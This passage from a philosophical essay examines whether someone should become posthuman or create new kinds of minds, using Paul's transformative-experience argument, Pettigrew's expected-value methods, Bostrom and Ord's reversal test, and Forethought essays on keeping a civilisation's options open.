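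Paul's argument starts from the standard account of rational choice. You list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a value and a probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities. When you are deciding how to live, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like for you. Paul calls this its subjective value. If you have tasted chocolate and strawberry ice cream, you can judge their subjective values by imagining eating them. But you can't imagine a vampire's experiences, so you don't know what value to give them. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) calls this gap "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value".

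Becoming a vampire could also change what you care about. You might hate the thought of drinking blood now and love it afterwards, and you would have to decide which attitude should guide your choice. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" for this reason, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Transformative Experience*. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes your values. Acquiring an emotion that no human has felt could easily do both.

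Paul's argument is about how people can reason, so one option could still be better than the other. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) describes someone who decides whether to take an umbrella by copying Mary Poppins. If rain is likely and he hates getting wet, taking one is the right choice, but he makes it for a bad reason. Similarly, becoming posthuman might be the right choice for the woman even if she has no good way to work that out.

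### Betting on one's own values

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew argues that someone facing such a choice can treat ignorance of their own values like any other uncertainty. People who don't know whether it will rain give rain a probability. Someone who doesn't know how much they would value a new life can likewise list the possible values and give each a probability. They can do this without knowing what the life would be like, as long as they know how much they might value it.

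Pettigrew's main example is adopting a child. He supposes that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. A person who has no other evidence, and whose application is certain to succeed, can then expect

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If staying childless is worth 0, adopting is slightly worse, even though 70% of parents are glad to be parents.

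The woman can use the same method. Suppose that staying human is worth 10 to her. Becoming posthuman is worth 100 if it goes well, which has a probability of 0.6, and −100 if it goes badly, which has a probability of 0.4. The expected value of changing is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20,

so she should change. More generally, if p is the probability that it goes well, changing is worth 200p − 100. This equals 10 when p is 0.55, so below that she should stay human.

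| Chance that it goes well | Value if it goes badly | Expected value of changing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −100 | 20 | Change |
| 55% | −100 | 10 | Equal |
| 50% | −100 | 0 | Stay |
| 60% | −150 | 0 | Stay |

If someone were deciding whether to become posthuman, nobody could tell whether her chance of a good outcome was 60% or 50%. Prospective parents can survey millions of parents, but she can consult only a few posthumans, who may not be reliable. Nobody can check the values she assigns to the outcomes either. If she values her present life at 10 and a good posthuman life at 100, she is judging the posthuman life to be ten times as valuable without knowing what it is like.

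The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that even a good survey may not be enough for a major decision. A gay man who wants to adopt may know how parents in general feel but be unable to rule out that gay fathers feel quite differently. Pettigrew points out that a doctor faces the same problem with a treatment that cured 98% of patients in a trial, because her patient may belong to a group that responds differently. Most people would still want the doctor to use the treatment, but she has trial results, whereas the woman's 60% is little more than a guess.

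A tiny probability can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that posthuman life is worth a million, that chance adds 100 to the expected value, five times as much as all the other possibilities together. An equal chance of suffering worth minus a million subtracts 100. If she includes both, her decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and she has no idea which is. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) discusses a similar argument, "the nontrivial probability gambit", in which a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

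She could avoid the problem by assuming that no life is worth more than 1,000 or less than −1,000. A one in 10,000 chance would then change the total by at most 0.1. But she doesn't know whether there are limits or where they are, so she would be choosing them mainly to get a sensible answer. The calculation can still show how confident she would need to be, but it can't make her that confident.

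Paul accepts that people can form such probabilities, but objects that someone who becomes a parent because of statistics about other people is alienated from the decision. Pettigrew answers that he would consult other parents to learn about himself, not to do whatever the majority does. He would stop relying on a survey if he discovered that the people in it had completely different values from his in other parts of life. This seems a good answer, since asking friends about parenthood doesn't usually make the decision any less one's own.

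Paul suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like. This works well for trying Vegemite but is less helpful for a change that lasts a thousand years, because the woman would discover what it is like near the beginning and then have to live with it.

### Whose values should count?

The calculation so far has ignored the possibility that the woman's values will change. Pettigrew proposes judging a whole life by the values that a person holds at each time in it, with a weight for each time. Suppose that the woman would always value a human life at 10 if she stayed human. As a human she values becoming posthuman at −50, but as a posthuman she would value it at 50. If her human values have a weight of w and her posthuman values have the rest, changing is worth

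50 × (1 − w) − 50 × w = 50 − 100w.

This equals 10 when w is 0.4, so she should change only if her human values have less than 40% of the weight. If every year counts equally, and she would spend 40 years as a human and 960 as a posthuman, w is 0.04 and changing is worth 46. But weighting every year equally would also favour a change that made her spend 960 years happily pushing a boulder.

She could give less weight to future values the more they differ from her present ones. Pettigrew sees why this would appeal to a left-wing voter who might become right-wing and doesn't want to vote now as that future self would. But people who discounted their future values heavily might decide against having children simply because parents care about different things, which he thinks would be a mistake. Asking which values she wants to have doesn't help much either, because the values she wants can change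 too. A person who now thinks it best to put friends before family may think the opposite after adopting a child.

### Are people just attached to what they have?

The woman may be reluctant to change only because she is used to being human. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60% of those with the reliable supply and 58% of those with the cheaper, less reliable one chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

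Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this kind of bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, they should consider whether decreasing it would make things better. If they think that would be worse too, they should explain why the present amount is about right. For example, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about the effects of much longer lives, but didn't want people to live shorter lives either. Bostrom and Ord think the council should have given its readers a reason to believe that present lifespans are best.

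One possible reason is that the change itself would be too costly or risky, and a second version of the test addresses this. Suppose that a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that scientists have a safe, permanent treatment that exactly makes up for the loss. Most people would want the treatment. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. People who accept both the treatment and the later gain have little reason to oppose the same treatment when there has been no poison.

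The test works best for modest changes to something familiar. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive when the change is very large, because a wide range is more likely to contain a point beyond which things get worse. A pianist who practises for three hours a day might benefit from a fourth hour but not from a twentieth. They also imagine repeating the story of the poison many times, until people are far more intelligent than today, and challenge their opponents to say when anyone should have preferred the brain damage. This is a good challenge about intelligence, but it is hard to extend to an emotion nobody has had. The reverse of gaining a new emotion is losing an old one. Most people would hate to lose the ability to love, but they know what love is worth, and a new emotion might be more like dread than love.

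Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature or humour, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about what greater intelligence would bring counts strongly in its favour. But the tribe couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either, so the example gives no reason to think that unimaginable benefits are more likely than unimaginable harms.

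### Small steps and ways back

The woman's choice becomes much easier if she can change her mind. Suppose she can be posthuman for a year and return to human life if it goes badly, and that the bad year would reduce the value of her life from 10 to 5. With a 60% chance of success, trying it is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62,

compared with 20 for the permanent change. The probability of success at which trying it is only as good as staying human drops from 55% to about 5%.

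This assumes that she would come back whenever posthuman life was worse, but the change might make her want to stay anyway. She could arrange for doctors to bring her back after a year whatever she said, and then decide again as a human. But she might remember little of the year, or find human life drab after it, as Berkeley expected of anyone who had been an angel. A year of extreme suffering could also be far worse than the example allows.

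She could also change a little at a time. In Bostrom's story, the early improvements are easy to imagine. A person concentrates better, follows longer arguments and notices structure in music that she used to miss. She comes to prefer playing the saxophone in a jazz band to watching four hours of television a day. She can stop if she dislikes a change, and a change she likes puts her in a better position to imagine the next.

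Small steps carry the danger Carlsmith described, since she could approve of each one and still end up somewhere she would have refused to go. Stopping could also become harder if her friends and colleagues kept going. But after fifty small steps, she would know much more about the fifty-first than she could today about a single leap to the same point.

### Becoming such a mind and creating one

The woman will also want to know whether the posthuman would still be her. Bostrom supposes that Mr Bloggs considers Haydn's life better than his own. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, so he would probably cease to exist. Becoming posthuman need not involve such losses. Bostrom thinks the case for remaining the same person is strongest under seven conditions:

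- (a) The process adds or improves capacities without sacrificing existing ones.
- (b) It happens gradually, over a long time.
- (c) The person chooses every step freely and competently.
- (d) She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
- (e) She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) She keeps many of her relationships.
- (g) The change makes sense as part of her life story and fits her view of herself.

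Condition (c) raises Paul's problem again, because it is unclear how anyone could competently choose an experience they can't imagine. Small steps would help with this as well as with (b).

Bostrom doesn't think all seven conditions are necessary. Growing up breaks at least one of them, since children lose the ability to learn a new language without an accent, and few adults remember being babies. He argues that if people survive growing up, they could survive becoming posthuman. If they don't survive growing up in some strict sense, not surviving in that sense can't be so bad, because nobody thinks children should avoid growing up. This second point is weaker for adults, who have plans and attachments that babies lack and could lose more by becoming someone else.

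The choice also depends on how likely the woman is to survive the change as herself. Suppose staying human is worth 10 to her, and changing is worth 20 if she survives and 0 if a different person takes her place. If q is the probability that she survives, changing has an expected value of 20q, so it is better than staying human only if q is above 0.5.

Creating a posthuman mind from scratch doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has to survive a change. It also avoids Paul's problem in its original form, because the new mind has no earlier values to betray and its creators are not trying to work out what their own future will be like. No existing person needs to know what its experiences will be like, just as parents don't need to know what it will be like to be their child.

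The creators still have to judge whether the mind's life will be good, and in some ways this is harder than choosing for themselves. The mind can't agree to anything beforehand. If they make it love its life, they will learn little from its approval. It has no earlier life to return to, and ending the trial might mean killing somebody who wants to live.

The reasons for creating a mind may also be weaker than the reasons for improving one. Bostrom and Ord discuss the view that we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general duty to create more people, however happy they would be. On this view, nobody misses out if we never create a blissful mind. Most people who hold this view would still object to creating a mind that would suffer terribly. They would therefore need much stronger evidence that a new mind's life would be good than the woman needs about her own.

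### Choosing for a whole civilisation

A civilisation that could create new kinds of minds might make choices that nobody could later undo. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways present values could last for an extremely long time. Immortal people could stay in power, designers could choose the desires of the minds that come after them, and people who could edit their own beliefs might make themselves permanently certain of their religion or politics.

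A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* expects the opposite. They think that self-modification would be like faster evolution, and that people who fixed their values would lose to those who could still change. That is plausible while groups are competing, but less so if one group has already won.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests keeping options open by delaying such decisions and making major new laws temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. MacAskill thinks temporary agreements are especially suitable when nobody yet knows the right answer, as with what rights artificial minds should have. In Forethought's *Viatopia*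 (2026), he compares this approach to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness.

If a civilisation could last for a million years, waiting a century would take up one ten-thousandth of that time, so even a slightly better decision could justify the delay. But the delay would mostly harm the people who died during that century, some of whom might have wanted to become posthuman.

Waiting also makes sense only if later generations are likely to choose better. *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether powerful people would eventually agree on what is good and try to bring it about. MacAskill estimates that if civilisation survives, the future will on average achieve only 5% to 10% of the value it could have. This number is no easier to check than the woman's 60%, but it implies he doesn't expect wiser successors to put everything right by default.

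In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must have recognisably human values with people who think it must be radically different. Someone who wants human values to last has little reason to leave the decision to successors who may have edited their own values, but someone who wants whatever is truly valuable, and doesn't claim to know what that is, could trust those successors if they seemed likely to find out.

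Another participant in the thread compares society to a ship, and would rather improve the ship than steer it toward a distant, perfect island that it will probably never reach. Moorhouse hopes that similar actions will serve both aims for now, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He is also sympathetic to the worry about gambling on a slim chance of a great future, and says that the plan with the highest expected value need not be the right one. The woman could apply the same reasoning to the one in 10,000 chance of a life worth a million.

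Keeping options open still requires acting on present values. People today would have to decide which successors count as better informed, and stop anyone who tried to settle the matter early. They also have good enough reasons to forbid some things now, such as creating minds in agony. They could consistently let adults try small, reversible changes to themselves while postponing the creation of vast numbers of minds whose desires somebody else had chosen. Making a law temporary isn't enough to keep options open, though. If a law allowed engineers to create a new kind of mind and then expired after twenty years, those minds would still exist and would have their own views on whether to renew it.
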